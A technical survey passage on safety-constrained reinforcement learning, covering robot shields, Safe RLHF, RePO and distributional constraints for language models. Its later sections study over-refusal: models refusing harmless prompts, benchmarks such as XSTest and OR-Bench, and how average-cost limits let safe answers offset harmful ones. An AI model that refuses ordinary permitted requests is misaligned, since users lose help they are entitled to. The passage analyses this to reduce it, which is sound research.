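A small amount of lucky data can make an unsafe action look safe. In winter, the delivery robot has a 17% chance of completing five short trips without a fall. If it does, a shield that used the observed fall rate of zero would treat the short route as perfectly safe. The upper limit on the fall rate from a Clopper-Pearson interval would be 52%, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield would allow the short route on fewer than one trip in ten.

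Their experiments show the same difference. Shields that used observed frequencies often earned high reward but frequently fell below the required safety threshold when samples were few or moderate. Shields that used intervals met the threshold wherever they could be built. The safety estimates were coarse, however, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. One threshold was 99%, and 15 episodes can't distinguish a 1% failure rate from one several times higher.

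A shield can also miss a danger if its lookahead is too short. Brorholt and colleagues varied the lookahead distance in all five of their environments, and it affected safety most in Crossroads and Gravity. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. In Gravity, it earns reward for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing. Each table cell gives the final policy's average reward and its chance of an unsafe episode.

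| Steps ahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 24.61 / 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 19.36 / 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 13.55 / 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 / 0% | 8.27 / 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 / 0% | 1.24 / 1.5% |

In Crossroads, a shield that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer allowed a road that led to a violation 40% of the time. More data might not have corrected this, because part of the danger lay beyond the steps the shield checked. In Gravity, however, looking ahead 200 steps instead of 100 cut the risk from 4.0% to 1.5% but lost most of the remaining reward. An owner who accepted a 5% risk per episode would not have needed that extra caution.

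Kwon and colleagues' shield is weakest at the start of an episode. It applies the conformal margin only after collecting errors for 100 steps, so the margin is missing when the shield has the least information about the new conditions. The long-run bound does not reflect this gap because 100 steps make no difference to an infinite average, but they are a tenth of a 1,000-step episode. Kwon and colleagues also warn of "false confidence" if people trust the probabilistic guarantees where the assumptions fail, or where the earlier data did not cover extreme conditions. They recommend using the shield as one of several layers of protection and reporting how often it intervenes.

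Specification repair can weaken a guarantee after a single event. If a faulty sensor reported methane and high water together, the repair would treat the reading as real and excuse the agent from pumping whenever the sensor showed methane. Georgescu and colleagues did not test repair with incorrect sensor readings. None of the four papers reports a test in which a danger seemed to disappear and then returned, so they provide little evidence of how their methods would handle a temporary thaw.

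An owner can make a false all-clear less likely by requiring more evidence, but repeating the test weakens that protection. Suppose the robot may return to the short route after passing a test of 13 trips in a row on that route without a fall, and the test ends at the first fall. The robot has a 1% chance of passing in winter and an 88% chance in summer. But if it takes the test once a week during a 20-week winter, it has an 18% chance of passing at least once, and it falls in almost every test.

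Requiring 72 trips without a fall would practically eliminate false all-clears in winter. It would also make the robot fail 52% of its tests in summer, because even a 1% risk per trip makes a fall more likely than not over 72 trips. A better rule would count the falls instead of restarting after each one, so the robot could still pass with one fall in 110 trips.

The harm from wrongly loosening a constraint also depends on how quickly the agent can tighten it again. If the robot wrongly returned to the icy route but left it after the first fall, each mistake would cause one fall. An owner who can tolerate that might loosen the constraint on modest evidence and tighten it quickly. If the first fall could destroy the robot, tightening afterward would be too late, and the evidence for loosening would have to come from a simulator, a sensor or someone else's test.

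## Language models trained under safety constraints

Harm in text has no obvious unit, unlike a delivery robot's falls, which its owner can count. Developers who apply constrained reinforcement learning to a language model therefore have to learn the cost, a measure of harm, from people's judgements before they can limit it. The language model is the policy, and the user's prompt is its starting state. Each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the finished response receives a reward and a cost.

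### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score highly on the reward model. If annotators give only one preference per comparison, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two judgements. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness.

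Their method has four steps:

1. Annotators label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then rank responses to the same prompt, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.
2. A reward model $R$ learns the helpfulness rankings. A cost model $C$ learns the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
3. The language model $\pi$ trains with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier to solve
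$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d$$
where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the model's response. A further penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting version.
4. Researchers look for prompts that still produce harmful responses, add them to the data and repeat the process.

The cost model treats the probability that a response is harmful as $1/(1+e^{-C})$, where $C$ is the response's cost. A cost of 0 means a 50% chance, a cost of 5 means 99.3% and a cost of −5 means 0.7%. Because safe responses have negative costs, the multiplier can fall even when the budget is zero. A budget of zero would prevent this for a robot whose costs cannot be negative. The average cost of responses can also drop far below the budget, which lets the multiplier fall quickly.

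Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, for three rounds, with a budget of 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

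Annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). The learned multiplier did better than seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. None of these scores directly measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

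### How a safe answer can offset a harmful one

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a limit on the cost of every response, then replaced it with a limit on the average cost because the original was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. Suppose the first answer is a bread recipe and the second explains how to break into a house. The average cost is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer exceeds it.

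The cost scale makes this worse. Lowering the cost of the bread recipe from −5 to −10 cuts its chance of being harmful from 0.7% to almost nothing. In the average, that small improvement cancels an increase in the other answer's cost from 0 to 5, which raises its chance of being harmful from 50% to 99.3%. A limit on average cost can therefore encourage unnecessary caution on harmless prompts while leaving harmful answers in place. A limit on the average probability of harm would be harder to meet this way, since that average is about 50% for these two answers after the changes.

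Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, counts only the positive part of each cost. It trains the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C(x,y))\big]$$

along with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The bread recipe now contributes 0 instead of −10, so it cannot offset the burglary instructions.

The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. Each cell gives the share of responses with a cost of zero or less, the average cost, and the change in average reward from the starting model.

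| | Alpaca-7B | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44% / 6.24 / – | 42% / 7.51 / – |
| Safe RLHF | 91% / −12.50 / −0.71 | 77% / −6.92 / −1.20 |
| RePO | 96% / −13.85 / +1.01 | 91% / −12.43 / +0.16 |

After Safe RLHF training, 23% of Llama's responses were still unsafe, even though its average cost was well below zero. RePO made both models safer than Safe RLHF did, without reducing reward. However, these results were scored by the same reward and cost models that were used to train the language models, which could inflate the scores. On a partly different set of prompts, GPT-4 judged only 72% of the RePO-trained Alpaca's responses safe, though this was still better than Safe RLHF's 51%.

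RePO's penalty weight $\lambda$ can rise up to a cap but never falls. This matters less than it would for a Lagrangian agent, because RePO does not penalise responses that the cost model classifies as safe. But cost models can be wrong. Dai and colleagues' cost models misclassified about 15% of test responses in the second and third rounds. If a cost model consistently misclassifies harmless answers to some type of question as harmful, RePO will keep penalising those answers without ever lowering the penalty weight.

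### Later changes to the constraint

Safe RLHF also has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) introduces HC-RLHF, a method that provides a probabilistic guarantee. But the limit still applies to average cost, so a safe answer can offset a harmful one.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the trained model's responses from lowest to highest, does the same for a reference model, and compares the two lists rank by rank. If $Q(q)$ is the cost at rank $q$, where $q$ runs from 0 to 1, the constraint is

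$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The designer chooses the weights $w$, which can emphasise the most harmful responses.

With equal weights, this constraint does not fully prevent compensation. Suppose the reference model's two responses have costs of −1 and 4, and the trained model's have costs of −21 and 5. The first rank improves by 20, and the second gets worse, which counts as zero. The average improvement is 10, which satisfies the constraint at the $\kappa$ used in the experiments even though the worst response is more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee of lower risk therefore depends on no rank getting worse, which they say is typically close to true by the end of training. Putting all the weight on the higher-cost half would rule out this example.

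The results on Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, fit this analysis. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 92% for RAD with equal weights and 97% for the RAD version that counted only the most harmful responses. That version was less helpful than Safe RLHF, but three versions with more gradual weights reached 96% and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, limit excessive caution directly. For a refusal $y_r$, they require

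$$\pi(y_r \mid x) \ge \varepsilon_U \ \text{ for every unsafe prompt}, \qquad \pi(y_r \mid x) \le \varepsilon_H \ \text{ for every safe prompt}$$

Each training example has its own multiplier, so a hard prompt can have a high penalty without raising the penalty on easy ones. The method uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from fixed examples, rather than reinforcement learning, but the constraint could in principle work with either.

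Their model refused every unsafe test prompt, and its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell by 5%. For models trained with average limits or other baseline methods, win rates fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. Because the refusal rates were equal, the safety requirement does not explain the extra loss. Excessive refusals may not explain it either, because training with an average limit also moved the model further from its original behaviour, which could have made its answers worse.

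### Over-refusal and its benchmarks

Over-refusal is the rejection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program but which a model may refuse because of the word "kill". This refusal is over-conservative because it loses helpfulness unnecessarily, whereas the constraint makes that loss unavoidable when a request has no safe answer. Over-conservatism is easier to measure in language models than in most robot tasks because test designers know that the harmless request has a good, safe answer.

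Two benchmarks are commonly used to measure over-refusal. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) has 250 handwritten safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), Röttger and colleagues identified models' excessive reliance on particular words as a main cause of false refusals. OR-Bench (2025) has 80,000 harmless prompts that seem toxic, in ten categories. On either benchmark, the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. Unsafe prompts are also needed, because a model that answered everything would have an over-refusal rate of zero.

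Refusal rates from different papers are often not comparable. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) averages the rates on 214 of XSTest's safe prompts and 962 prompts from OR-Bench, counting both direct and indirect refusals. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) drops 52 of XSTest's safe prompts because they fall outside the developer's content policy. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* found that several models refused a much larger share of safe prompts on XSTest than on OR-Bench, so the same model can look overcautious on XSTest and well calibrated on OR-Bench.

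The method of detecting refusals can also distort the result. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a classifier for harmful content will correctly label a needless refusal as safe, and so miss the problem. Judges that specifically detect refusals are more reliable. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, two judges' measurements had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance.

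### What safety training does to refusals

No published study seems to measure over-refusal before and after constrained reinforcement learning with everything else held constant. The drop in reward under Safe RLHF in Peng and colleagues' experiments is only indirect evidence of over-refusal. Many of their test prompts invite harmful answers, so some of the lost reward may be unavoidable under the constraint.

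Over-refusal also occurs in safety training without a cost budget. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) examined models during fine-tuning on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Two models came to resist more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate on prompts that only seemed toxic rose above 20%. Early in training, the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10%. This happens because an update that makes refusal more likely for a harmful prompt also makes it more likely for any prompt the network processes similarly.

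A model can refuse too many safe prompts and too few unsafe ones. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained on fixed refusals refused 23 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (9.2%) but failed to refuse 24% of the unsafe ones. Making such a model more cautious overall would probably reduce the second error but increase the first.

Preference training can have a much larger effect. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. With standard ways of selecting the pairs, safety reached 100%, but the share of harmless prompts the model did not refuse fell as low as 51.82%. The paper attributes this drop to overfitting and reports a better balance with its own selection method.

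The wording of the training refusals can matter too. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that training a model towards human-written refusals, which the model would have been unlikely to produce, raised its refusal rate and made it forget other skills. Training it towards refusals it generated itself did not have these side effects.

Adding harmless training examples can reduce over-refusal if they resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted harmless phrases from harmful training prompts and built 248 harmless examples around them. These examples reduced over-refusal more than about 22,000 general instructions did.

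Over-refusal can also come from a classifier that screens prompts before the language model answers, much as a shield screens a robot's actions. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tests such detectors on OR-Bench. When a product uses both a classifier and a safety-trained model, an outside tester who sees only the refusal may be unable to tell which one caused it.

### Caution in a model that has stopped learning

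Developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it. If the released model refuses the same harmless question for a year, we can't tell from the refusals whether further training would correct it, because its weights haven't been updated in that time. This differs from the case of a robot that keeps learning but still avoids an icy route after the ice has thawed. The robot may lack evidence that the route is now safe, or may have lost the ability to learn from that evidence.

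Developers can sometimes use instructions to change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, but the instructions do not always have the intended effect. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models became more likely to refuse when the prompt invoked legal authority. Refusals can also vary within a conversation. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes a language lesson in which a model follows several instructions and then refuses a safe one.

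*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes LARA, a method that sets the balance between reward and cost while a frozen model generates text. A developer could make the model less cautious without retraining it. But if the cost estimate wrongly marks the Python question as dangerous, lowering the weight on cost would also weaken protection against requests that really are dangerous. Correcting the cost estimate would be more precise.

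Retraining can preserve a model's earlier caution. From the second round onwards, Safe RLHF penalises the new model for moving away from the previous round's model, even where that model refused needlessly. A model that almost always refuses a type of request also produces few answers for the reward model to score, so further reinforcement learning may do little to reduce these refusals unless the developers supply examples of good answers.
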